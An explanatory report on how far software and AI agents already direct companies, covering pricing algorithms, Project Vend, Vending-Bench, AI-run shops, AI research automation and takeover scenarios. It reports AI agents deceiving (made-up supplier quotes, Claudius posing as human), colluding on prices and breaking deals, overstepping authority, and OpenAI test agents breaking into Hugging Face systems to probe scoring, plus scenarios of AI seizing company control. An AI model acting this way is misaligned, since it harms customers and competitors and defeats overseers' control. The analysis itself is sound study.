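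A judge allowed the core of the FTC's case against Amazon to proceed in 2024 (IBTimes UK, *Shopping Elsewhere Will Not Save You*). Amazon asked the court in October 2026 to throw out the Nessie claims (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*). At the start of December, the two sides were still arguing over what the trial should cover (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Says Amazon Can't Cut Delivery From Antitrust Trial*). The trial is due to start on 29 March 2027 (MLex, *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*), and until then all claims about Nessie's purpose and profits remain allegations.

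### Advertising prices that nobody can predict

The FTC (2026) and 22 states sued Amazon again on 31 August 2026, this time over the auctions in which brands bid to appear at the top of search results. In a *second-price auction*, the winner pays only enough to beat the next bidder. The FTC alleges that Amazon kept describing its auctions as second-price after adding a "soft reserve price", a value that software sets for each advertising slot.

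Search Engine Journal's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Alleged $20 Billion Advertising Surcharge Scheme* explains how this works. Suppose a brand bids $2.00 for a click and needs only $1.20 to beat its nearest rival. Under the old rules it would pay about $1.20. With a soft reserve of $1.70 it pays $1.70, and with one of $2.50 it pays its full $2.00 bid. The FTC claims that winners of the most common type of advertisement paid their full bid 30 to 40 percent of the time in 2021 and roughly 80 percent by 2024. It also claims that the changes cost advertisers more than $20 billion.

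Amazon (2026) replies that the average cost of a click, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat from 2019 to 2024, while a growing share of clicks led to sales. It estimates that advertisers saved over $8 billion because its models choose advertisements by relevance as well as by bid. About 92 percent of placements go to someone other than the highest bidder. *Amazon's answer to the FTC is that the auction is unknowable* (Dina, 2026) points out that advertisers may have received better value and still have been misinformed about how Amazon set the price.

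Dina also reads Amazon's defence as conceding that nobody, including Amazon, can predict the reserve prices in advance. Amazon can still control the system by choosing what the prices are meant to achieve, just as a casino sets the odds without knowing where the ball will land. Both sides assume that Amazon made that choice. The FTC alleges that Amazon designed the new prices to maximise its own profit, as Larson, Soper and Sisco report in *US FTC sues Amazon over alleged $20 billion ad overcharging scheme*. Amazon says that reserves help to establish what each slot is worth. Unpredictable prices do make supervision harder, because a manager can check averages but can't tell whether any single price is right.

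### Rents recommended by one company

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to the owners and managers of apartment blocks. The US Justice Department alleged that the software used confidential information from competing landlords, and that some of its features limited rent cuts and kept competitors' prices aligned. The landlords allegedly gave RealPage their private data and followed its recommendations; the claim is not that the software discovered how to align prices by itself.

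According to The Independent's *DOJ touts victory for renters as deal is reached over ‘secret algorithm’*, landlords didn't have to follow the recommendations. But the software has a feature that resists price cuts, which makes it harder to override a recommendation to lower the rent than to raise it. RealPage argues that its use of the data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

Under a settlement with the Justice Department, RealPage must stop using competitors' confidential data to set current rents, and any confidential data it uses to train its models must be at least a year old. It must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price* (2025) reports that a monitor will oversee the company for three years. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. A federal judge has since approved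 the deal, but North Carolina is pursuing its own case, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

Renters have also sued, and on 15 October 2026 a court gave final approval to settlements in which 41 landlords and managers will pay $359.9 million. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that the payments will reflect estimated overcharges of 2 to 13 percent, depending on the area, or $30 to $195 a month on a rent that would otherwise have been $1,500. The landlords deny wrongdoing, the court hasn't ruled on the allegations, and the renters' claims against RealPage continue. The Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026) settled claims against one more landlord without any finding or admission of wrongdoing.

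North Carolina alleges that landlords used RealPage for about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of concentration calculated from market shares, would count those landlords as separate firms even if one company's software was setting all their rents. Whether the landlords were using AI assistance or had delegated the decision depends on how many of them reviewed the recommendations.

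### Fares and pay at Uber

When Uber started in Britain, it set fares by distance and time and kept a fixed share, at first 20 percent and later 25. Early in 2023 it introduced "dynamic" pricing in London. An algorithm now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately, using the location, the time, the chance that someone will cancel and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. When Uber's share was 25 percent, the driver received £15 from a £20 fare. If the algorithm charges the passenger £22 and pays the driver £13, Uber keeps 41 percent.

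Uber drivers can't see what a passenger paid, so they can't work out Uber's share of a trip. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) overcame this by using UK data-protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Through an organisation that represents gig workers, 258 drivers contributed records of 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

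Uber's median share of fares rose in the year after dynamic pricing arrived, and its share reached 50 percent on some trips. Passengers paid more, but drivers' average hourly pay fell after staying roughly flat in real terms since 2016. Most drivers earned less per hour, though a small number earned more. Drivers also spent more time waiting without pay and could no longer use past trips to predict what a new one would pay. In response to earlier press reports of very high shares, Uber said that these disappear when averaged over a week and that its overall share had been stable for years.

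The drivers were volunteers who had sought help from a campaigning organisation, so they may not be typical. The study also compares one period with another, and a rise in the number of drivers could have lengthened waiting times without any change in the algorithm. Having more drivers doesn't so easily explain why Uber's share of each fare grew.

Uber hasn't said what the algorithm is meant to achieve, but the money went where a manager at Uber would want it. Drivers can refuse a trip but can't change its price. Unless there is evidence that Uber's own staff couldn't change the price either, this is delegated concentration, and the drivers who lost control had never set the algorithm's aims.

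### Facebook's change of ranking in 2018

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts in order to encourage what it called "meaningful social interactions". Drawing on leaked internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described the scoring in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five, and a substantial comment up to thirty. Facebook adjusted these scores for how close the people were to each other. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as good for users' wellbeing, but managers were also worried that people were commenting and posting less.

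Facebook's own researchers then found effects that the managers hadn't asked for. Posts that made people angry drew many comments, so they spread further, and publishers and political parties adapted their posts. One Polish party told Facebook that the party's posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 percent negative. The researchers warned of unhealthy effects on news and politics.

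They also proposed remedies, including removing a boost for posts that the software expected long chains of people to share. According to an internal message, Zuckerberg was willing to test this but wouldn't introduce it widely if it noticeably reduced the interactions score. Facebook did make other changes, gradually lowering the weight of the angry emoji and setting it to zero in September 2020. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, while their activity stayed about the same.

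Facebook replied that political divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. A later experiment gives this defence some support. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) describes giving some users a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. These users saw less uncivil content, but after three months they were no less polarised. The evidence that the ranking changed what people posted and saw is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changed what they believed.

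### How algorithms can learn to keep prices high

In all these cases, the software did roughly what it was designed to do. Pricing algorithms may also come to charge high prices without being designed to.

Two competitors can keep prices high without talking if each expects the other to punish a price cut. Suppose two shops each earn €100 a week from kettles at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns €150 that week. The other shop then cuts its own price sharply, and prices recover slowly, so the first shop earns €40, €60, €80 and €100 over the next four weeks. Its total for the five weeks is €430, €70 less than if it had kept its price high. Economists call keeping prices high in this way *tacit collusion*. It is generally legal, because laws against price-fixing require some kind of agreement.

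*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) tested whether simple programs would discover this strategy by trial and error. Two simulated firms each used *Q-learning*, in which a program keeps a table of how much profit it expects, now and in future, from each price in each situation. Each firm chose from 15 prices, and a situation was the pair of prices charged in the previous period. This gave 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries in each program's table.

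After every sale period, a program updates the entry for the price it has just charged:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × best entry in the new situation)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight given to the future. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old entry is 5.00, the profit is 0.30 and the best entry in the new situation is 5.20. The new entry is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20) ≈ 5.04, so the program now rates that price slightly higher. The program often tries random prices early on, then does so less and less. The programs could not exchange messages, and nobody told them to cooperate.

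Calvano and colleagues scored profits on a scale from 0, the profit under full competition, to 1, the profit of a perfect cartel. In their main example, those two profits were about 0.223 and 0.337 per firm. The programs scored about 0.85, a profit of about 0.32 each. The score fell to about 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four, so more competitors weakened collusion but did not end it.

The programs might have set high prices simply because they had failed to learn how to compete. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its own price in the next period, and both prices then rose back to the old level over several more periods. The programs had learned to punish price cuts, usually by enough that the firm that made the cut lost more than it gained.

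It is less certain how far this applies outside the simulation. The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods before their behavior stabilized, and 500,000 periods would take nearly 1,400 years at one price change a day. Firms could train their software in a simulation beforehand, but they would have to guess how their real competitors would react. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes in its review of this research that the stability of high prices depends on the timing of price changes and on what the firms can observe. *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) shows that programs trading stored electricity can appear to collude because they stop experimenting too early. If that is why prices stay high, better software might compete harder.

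### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark, Ershov and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect in a real market. German petrol stations have to report every price change to the authorities, and pricing software became widely available to them around 2017. The stations don't report whether they use the software, so Assad and colleagues treated a station as an adopter when several measures of its pricing shifted suddenly at about the same time: how often it changed its prices, by how much, and how quickly it responded to its rivals.

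A station might buy the software because its business is already improving. To account for this, Assad and colleagues used decisions by the brands' headquarters, which make a station more likely to adopt the software for reasons that have little to do with local conditions.

Adoption raised average margins by about 9 percent, but only at stations with a competitor nearby, which suggests that the software wasn't simply better at judging what customers would pay. In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 percent if both did, enough to turn a margin of 8 cents a litre into about 10. The increase began only about a year after both had adopted, as one might expect if the software needed time to learn.

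This is the best evidence that pricing algorithms have weakened competition outside a laboratory, but the study included no direct observation of the software at work. The software may have learned to punish price cuts, or it may have followed a fixed rule to match any cut within minutes. Such a rule would make cutting prices pointless without any learning, but it wouldn't readily explain the year's delay.

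### Language models as price-setters

A firm can now skip the long training and ask a language model to set its prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of agents based on GPT-4 in a simulated market much like Calvano and colleagues'. In each of 300 periods, each agent saw past prices, its own profits and its earlier notes, then chose a price. The agents charged more than competing firms would, although nobody had told them to collude and they couldn't communicate.

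The result also depended on how the instructions were worded. All the agents were told to maximise long-run profit. One version added that undercutting a competitor usually sells more goods, and another warned against actions that would harm profitability. Prices were substantially higher with the warning. Fish and colleagues traced part of the effect to reasoning in the agents' notes about price wars.

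Other experiments had similar results. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 study in which firms run by language models chose how much of several goods to sell and ended up dividing the market between them, again without communicating. The paper's own experiment is a replication of this study. The paper also describes work by Affonso (2026), in which an online platform and its sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of customers' AI shopping assistants.

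All these markets are artificial and resemble textbook examples that a language model has probably read about. A real shop has thousands of products, new competitors and customers who change their minds, any of which might disrupt the pattern. But the models needed only a few hundred periods, so the objection that learning would take centuries doesn't apply to them.

### Has any of this software pursued aims that nobody chose?

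| Case | Objective | Who chose it | Who could override | Who gained or lost | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's ordering | Profitable stock levels | Senior leaders | Vendor managers, if they justified it | Amazon saved staff time; no published amount | Journalists' and former employees' accounts |
| Project Nessie | Higher profit, or avoiding very low prices (disputed) | Amazon's managers | Managers, who switched it on and off | Over $1 billion to Amazon at shoppers' expense | Allegation; trial due in March 2027 |
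| Amazon's advertising auctions | Amazon's profit, or fair value for each slot (disputed) | Amazon | Amazon; advertisers could only change their bids | Advertisers lost over $20 billion, or saved over $8 billion | Allegation; lawsuit filed in August 2026 |
| RealPage | Landlords' rental income | RealPage and its customers | Landlords | Estimated overcharges of 2 to 13 percent | Settlements without admission; some claims continue |
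| Uber | Undisclosed | Uber | Uber; drivers could only refuse trips | Uber's share rose; most drivers earned less per hour | Researchers' finding |
| Facebook's ranking | Interactions score | Zuckerberg and other managers | Managers, who accepted some changes and resisted others | Angry posts gained reach; no figure in money | Leaked internal findings; Facebook has changed the weights |
| German petrol stations | Probably the station's profit | Station owners and brands | Station owners | Margins up 28 percent where both of two stations adopted | Researchers' finding |

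Most of these firms appear to have delegated decisions to software but kept control of its aims. When people lost money, they were usually customers, drivers or advertisers, who had no say in those aims. The Facebook and petrol-station cases need a closer look because the software in both did things its owners may not have expected.

Facebook's ranking system promoted more anger than its managers wanted. Its designers had set it to favour posts that drew comments, whether or not they were angry, and angry posts drew comments. When Facebook changed the ranking weights, the results changed too. Most troublingly, managers held back a correction because they valued the engagement score. This kind of ordinary human failure also occurs in firms without software.

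Learned collusion comes closer in one respect, because nobody chose the conduct. An owner who buys pricing software may never find out that it punishes a neighbour's price cuts. But the punishment is only a means to profit, which the owner wanted and is getting. Kenton and colleagues would test this by changing the consequences, for example by pairing a program with a competitor whose prices never react. A program that was still experimenting should learn that undercutting is now profitable and start doing it, whereas one whose goal was high prices rather than profit would keep them high. Calvano and colleagues' programs calculate only profit, so they would almost certainly undercut the competitor.

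The experiments with language models make it more plausible that a firm could pursue an aim nobody chose. A manager could pick either version of Fish and colleagues' instructions without realising that the choice would affect how hard the firm competed. If the manager would have rejected the higher prices for fear of a price-fixing inquiry, the firm would be charging prices that nobody there wanted. Even then, someone who noticed could rewrite the instructions in a minute, so the case meets only part of the definition of AI direction and doesn't show whether an AI would resist correction.

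The decisions in these cases are also all similar in that a firm makes them millions of times and quickly learns whether each choice worked. This makes setting prices, placing orders and ranking posts easy to hand to an algorithm. People at these firms still decided which companies to buy, which products to launch and which objectives to give the software.

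## How far AI systems already run companies

Running a company also involves decisions that come up only once, such as what to sell, whom to hire and when to drop a product. Since 2025 a few experimenters have given a language model some money, let it make such decisions, and published the results.

### An AI shopkeeper in an office

*Project Vend* describes how Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run. The model, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the office messaging service.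 People from Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It bought metal cubes, a joke among the staff, and sold them for less than it had paid. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. After an employee pointed out that a 25 percent staff discount made little sense when 99 percent of the customers were staff, Claudius announced the end of discounts, then resumed them within days. At one point it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer.

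Anthropic suspected that Claudius agreed to too much because it was trained to be a helpful assistant. A company run by such a manager would not gain much power, and its direction would depend on who had talked to the manager last.

The follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), describes Claudius running the shop better than before. Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, gave it a customer database and a web browser, and made sure it could always see what it had paid for each item. The business spread to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic thought one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow a procedure and check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price.

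Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent that served as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite its chief executive. The two agents used the same model and so had many of the same blind spots, which is a reason to doubt that one copy of a model can supervise another.

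Staff kept finding new ways to trick the two agents. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions to be delivered in January, which a 1958 US law forbids. Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage, to guard the fridge, although it had no authority to hire anyone. It also announced that a member of staff had won an election to be the real chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to take back control. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal had their own machine and talked it into giving away its entire stock.

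According to Anthropic's account of its office vending machine business, AI agents made most of the daily decisions but needed a person's approval to spend money. In the second phase, the agent Claudius had no way to make payments, so that it would have to check with a person before buying anything. People also delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and got the agents out of trouble. This account doesn't support the description in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) of the premise as letting an AI run a business with no human input.

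The business was also very small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven machines with total sales of just over $14,000. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reported in 2026 that the machine at Anthropic was still running and that OpenAI and xAI had machines too.

### What the agents do when only money counts

Andon Labs also tests models on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs the business for a simulated year and may face late deliveries and suppliers who try to cheat it. The score is the average over five runs. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned a starting balance of $500 into just over $8,000, while Gemini 3 Pro ended with just under $5,500.

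In another version, called Arena, several agents run competing machines in the same place. The newest results, from July 2026, come from a contest between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They could email each other under pseudonyms, and Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of how they tried to fix prices. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

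The betrayal makes sense if the aim is money. At $2.15 a seller makes 65 cents a bottle, so if 300 customers divide evenly among three machines, each machine earns $65. A machine that charges a cent less and attracts all 300 earns $192. (The number of customers is invented.)

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* says that it also broke 11 truces with its competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It made up quotes from rival suppliers when bargaining, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. It noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved toward similar arrangements.

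Unlike Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs, the Arena agents made explicit agreements, by email. Companies that did the same could face prosecution.

None of this shows an AI with aims of its own, because Andon Labs scored the agents on how much money they ended up with, and they lied and broke promises to get more. An owner might be horrified by the methods but would still have chosen the goal. The methods also varied from model to model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by that model and fewer price cartels than with the models before it, but Opus 4.8 also earned less. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back toward the earlier models. Andon Labs thinks that models misbehave if their training rewarded them for it, and that they find ways to justify this to themselves.

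A shopkeeper who upgraded from one of these models to the other could therefore get a less honest manager without changing the instructions. How the business behaved would depend partly on how the developer had trained the model, and the shopkeeper would have no say in that.

If honest models always earned less, competition would push companies toward dishonest ones. These results don't show that, because the models also differ in general ability, and Opus 4.8 may have earned less for reasons unrelated to its honesty. Models might also behave differently in a real market where, unlike in the simulation, competitors can sue and regulators can investigate.

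### A shop and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card to run it. Luna chose the shop's name, stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired two people.

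The text of SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) does not fully support its headline. One of the founders, Lukas Petersson, said people had helped with the lease and permits. The staff take instructions from the AI, Luna, but Andon Labs employs and pays them, and the company promises that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. Luna interviewed candidates without telling them at the start that their boss would be an AI, and it failed to schedule anyone for the opening day.

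By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGATE reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny afternoon and its revenue far below what Andon Labs was paying to run the model. Five months' rent would be $37,500, which would account for most of the loss if it came out of Luna's budget. Few shops of this kind would cover that rent in their first months, whoever managed them. But the reporter also found that Luna stocked little that anyone needed, and he had to order his soft drink from Luna by telephone while a clerk stood at the counter.

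In August Luna dismissed an employee, which several news sites reported as the first firing by an AI manager. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) explains that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. People at Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

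This looks more like AI assistance than delegation, because Luna made its recommendation only because people had asked the question, and the recommendation took effect only because people approved it. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, suspected that the humans had led Luna to the decision, and called the shop a marketing tool for Andon Labs. The company benefits from dramatic stories about AI managers, but it also published the details that made this story less dramatic.

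Luna's staff also had more freedom than its title as manager suggests. The dismissed employee once asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna agreed and then reversed its decision, but the employee bought them anyway. Another employee, Felix Carson, told IEEE Spectrum that he sometimes ignored Luna's requests because he didn't want to leave the shop floor. He also said that Luna kept asking him to pick up a loose coaster, which was actually an electrical cover. "It's almost like I'm running the store", he said, though he also called Luna a decent manager.

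The second business, a café in Stockholm, opened the same month under an agent called Mona. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for baristas and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu required. An Andon Labs employee blamed the model's limited memory, saying that Mona lost track of old orders once they dropped out of the text the model could process at one time. By mid-May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget.

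Six months later the café was doing no better. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that running the model often cost at least as much as the café took in. By then Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer model from OpenAI, according to *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*, published by the Vietnamese news site Kenh14. The site also reports that when pastries were going to waste in the summer, Mona stopped ordering fresh food and kept only a wrapped chocolate ball that doesn't spoil. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, found nothing to eat and left.

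If that account is right, Mona was acting as though its goal was to avoid waste, although Andon Labs had told it to run a profitable café. This is a small version of the planning system that favours volume over profit. But Mona may simply have misjudged what would be profitable, since it could count the pastries in the bin more easily than the customers who walked out. Showing Mona what the lost lunches were worth would test this. If it then ordered pastries again, it had misjudged profit, but if it still refused, avoiding waste would have become a goal in its own right. In both cases, Andon Labs could overrule Mona by ordering the pastries itself.

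### Claims that AI runs other firms

Companies have announced AI chief executives since before ChatGPT was released. In 2022 the Chinese games company NetDragon named a "virtual humanoid robot" called Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. Its announcement, *NetDragon Appoints its First Virtual CEO*, described Tang Yu as, among other things, a data hub and analytical tool to support decisions. People could still have been making the decisions, and the job title doesn't show which ones, if any, they had handed over.

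In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that is supposed to let anyone hand a business to AI agents with access to email, telephone, banking and a web browser. AI Post, a Korean trade publication, reported at the end of November that Andon Labs was recruiting businesses through a waiting list. If Pion opens widely, researchers could soon have far more AI-run businesses to study, including some whose owners care more about profit than research.

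An assessor who hears that an AI runs a company should ask who signed its contracts, whose name is on the bank account, and what happened the last time the AI and a person disagreed. At the San Francisco shop, Andon Labs signed the lease, provides the money, employs the staff and controls the computers, so it could close the business in an afternoon. Luna, the shop's AI agent, told Sherwood News that Andon Labs managed the infrastructure Luna ran on. A model's statements about its own circumstances aren't reliable, but this one fits everything else known about the shop.

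Most of these businesses also fail the first of the assessor's checks, because they have been losing resources. They show that a language model can open a business with some help but struggles to keep one going for months. They are weaker evidence of what a large company could do with better models, specialised software and staff to correct the mistakes. Anthropic argued after the first phase of Project Vend that an AI manager doesn't have to be perfect for companies to use it, only competitive with a person at a lower cost.

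### How much of their own work AI developers have automated

If AI systems start directing companies, they will probably do so first at the companies that build AI. Staff there use the most capable models before customers do. These companies are also trying to automate their own research, including the training of new models, so a goal that nobody chose could pass from one generation of models to the next.

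Anthropic published an index of this automation in September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. It found that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude leads work when it carries the work forward itself under human supervision. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to produce the ratings. A model might overrate work done by a model like itself, so 26 percent may be too high. The rise is harder to dismiss, because the same bias would have inflated the February figure too, unless the later ratings were more lenient.

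The index also measures something narrower than control of the company, because the person who leads a project decides how to run it, but someone else has usually decided to fund it. Claude could lead 90 percent of the projects at Anthropic while people chose all of them. It could also lead only 10 percent and still have great influence, if its advice determined which projects went ahead. An assessor would want to know how often people rejected Claude's suggestions about what to work on.

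Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company added to its software in May, but this evidently doesn't mean that Claude led most of the research.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that a person had to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

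That figure leaves out the tasks that failed. For example, if agents attempted 100 tasks and completed 60, they completed fewer than 30 without help. Both companies sell these models and need investors, so they have reasons to make their progress look impressive. They also have reasons to be cautious, because claims of self-improving AI attract regulators.

By OpenAI's figures, agents account for over three quarters of the research time spent at the company, up from about half in June. This counts an agent's working day the same as a person's, which probably overstates what agents contribute, since a company can run hundreds of them on a problem that one good researcher would have solved in a morning. Customers and suppliers could not have noticed the shift to agents from their own dealings with the company.

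The best outside check is small. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

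Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail, researchers may be hard to please when someone else tackles their question, and the newest models may do better. Still, the result suggests why Anthropic and OpenAI can automate so much work and still need supervisors. The agents could build and run an experiment, but they couldn't produce a result that experts in the question accepted. Setting a company's direction takes more of this kind of judgment than coding does, so a model is less likely to be making those decisions well already, though it could be making them badly if its managers had stopped checking.

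### What the Hugging Face incident shows about detection

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

Agents at OpenAI, a leading developer, have pursued ends that the company had not approved. This makes it more plausible that AI systems acquire goals nobody chose, which is one part of the prior for AI direction. It is not an example of AI direction, because the agents weren't deciding what OpenAI did as a business, and the company moved to contain them once it knew.

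Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing what had carried it out. OpenAI had the logs, but it didn't conclude until four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

Outsiders therefore have a good chance of noticing when an agent harms someone who keeps security records and is willing to publish them, but almost no chance of noticing when an agent slants a forecast for its own managers, because nobody outside the company would have anything to report. The incident is evidence that capable systems don't always hide successfully, but outsiders will mostly hear about the conspicuous incidents.

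### An AI in the chief executive's chair

Some people think that AI systems will next take over the management of the companies that built them. *A model of the final phase*, a LessWrong post from the time of ChatGPT-4.5, proposes treating the leading models as the *de facto* chief executives of their companies, as if ChatGPT rather than Sam Altman made OpenAI's decisions and Grok ran Elon Musk's companies. The post suggests that this may already be "half-true", because Altman and Musk surely consult their models about tactics and strategy.

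An executive who only consults a model can look the same in a meeting as one who obeys it. An investigator could tell them apart by comparing many of the model's recommendations with what the executive then did, especially where the executive had first written down a different view.

The prediction assumes that models will soon be good at the job. One reader of the post thought they still lacked three things: the ability to remember and pursue a plan over a long period, persuasiveness, and experience of managing particular people and products. The reader guessed the first might take another two and a half years. The trials of 2026 suggest that memory is still a serious problem, since Luna forgot its own attendance policy and Mona forgot what it had ordered. But a chief executive has assistants who keep records, and a model in that job would too.

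In a related thought experiment, an AI developer replaces its researchers, its sales staff and finally its chief executive with models, and keeps only the technicians who look after its data centres. At least at first, customers would still receive the same service, suppliers and technicians would still get paid, and shareholders could still sell their shares, so little would change for anyone outside the company.

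However, humans would lose two sources of control over an automated company. If it broke the law, a court could still imprison the nominal chief executive, but that might not change what the company did. Staff would also lose the power to walk out. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. If models did the employees' work, any such power would belong to the models. The conflict Patel expects between an automated firm and its shareholders could then be about control of the company as well as information.

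A model could come to run a company in three ways. It might seize control against the wishes of the people there. The board might openly appoint it chief executive. Or managers might keep their titles and meetings but have the model write their letters and plans, which they would approve without really checking. The third way would be the hardest to see from outside. It could happen without the model defying anyone, as long as each manager found that checking the model's work made it worse.

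Even then, if the owners could still correct the model's aims, the company would just be an extreme case of delegation. People who instead expect AI to direct companies usually believe that current methods of training models to share their developers' aims will fail.

### Automated companies that no single mind directs

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described a different danger in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his story, several companies sell software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them, and the software gradually replaces people at every level, up to the chief executive. The companies that automate most can negotiate and deliver faster, so they increasingly trade with each other, forming what Critch calls a production web.

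No AI in the story plans to take over. Each company pursues a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which its software learned to do by imitating human business leaders. As the companies produce more and more, it becomes hard for people to tell whether this activity is good for them. By the time they are sure it isn't, the companies are too well defended and too involved in meeting basic needs for anyone to stop them. Critch argues that replacing any one company or system would make little difference, because another would take over its role.

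Critch's story assumes that automated companies beat those with human managers, that governments don't coordinate to restrain them, and that their owners can't or won't restrain them either. Critics can reasonably question the last assumption, because if each company's software really served its shareholders, they could tell it to stop before it ruined the world they live in. The story's explanation is competition. A company that slowed down would lose business to one that didn't, so its shareholders would suffer without preventing the harm.

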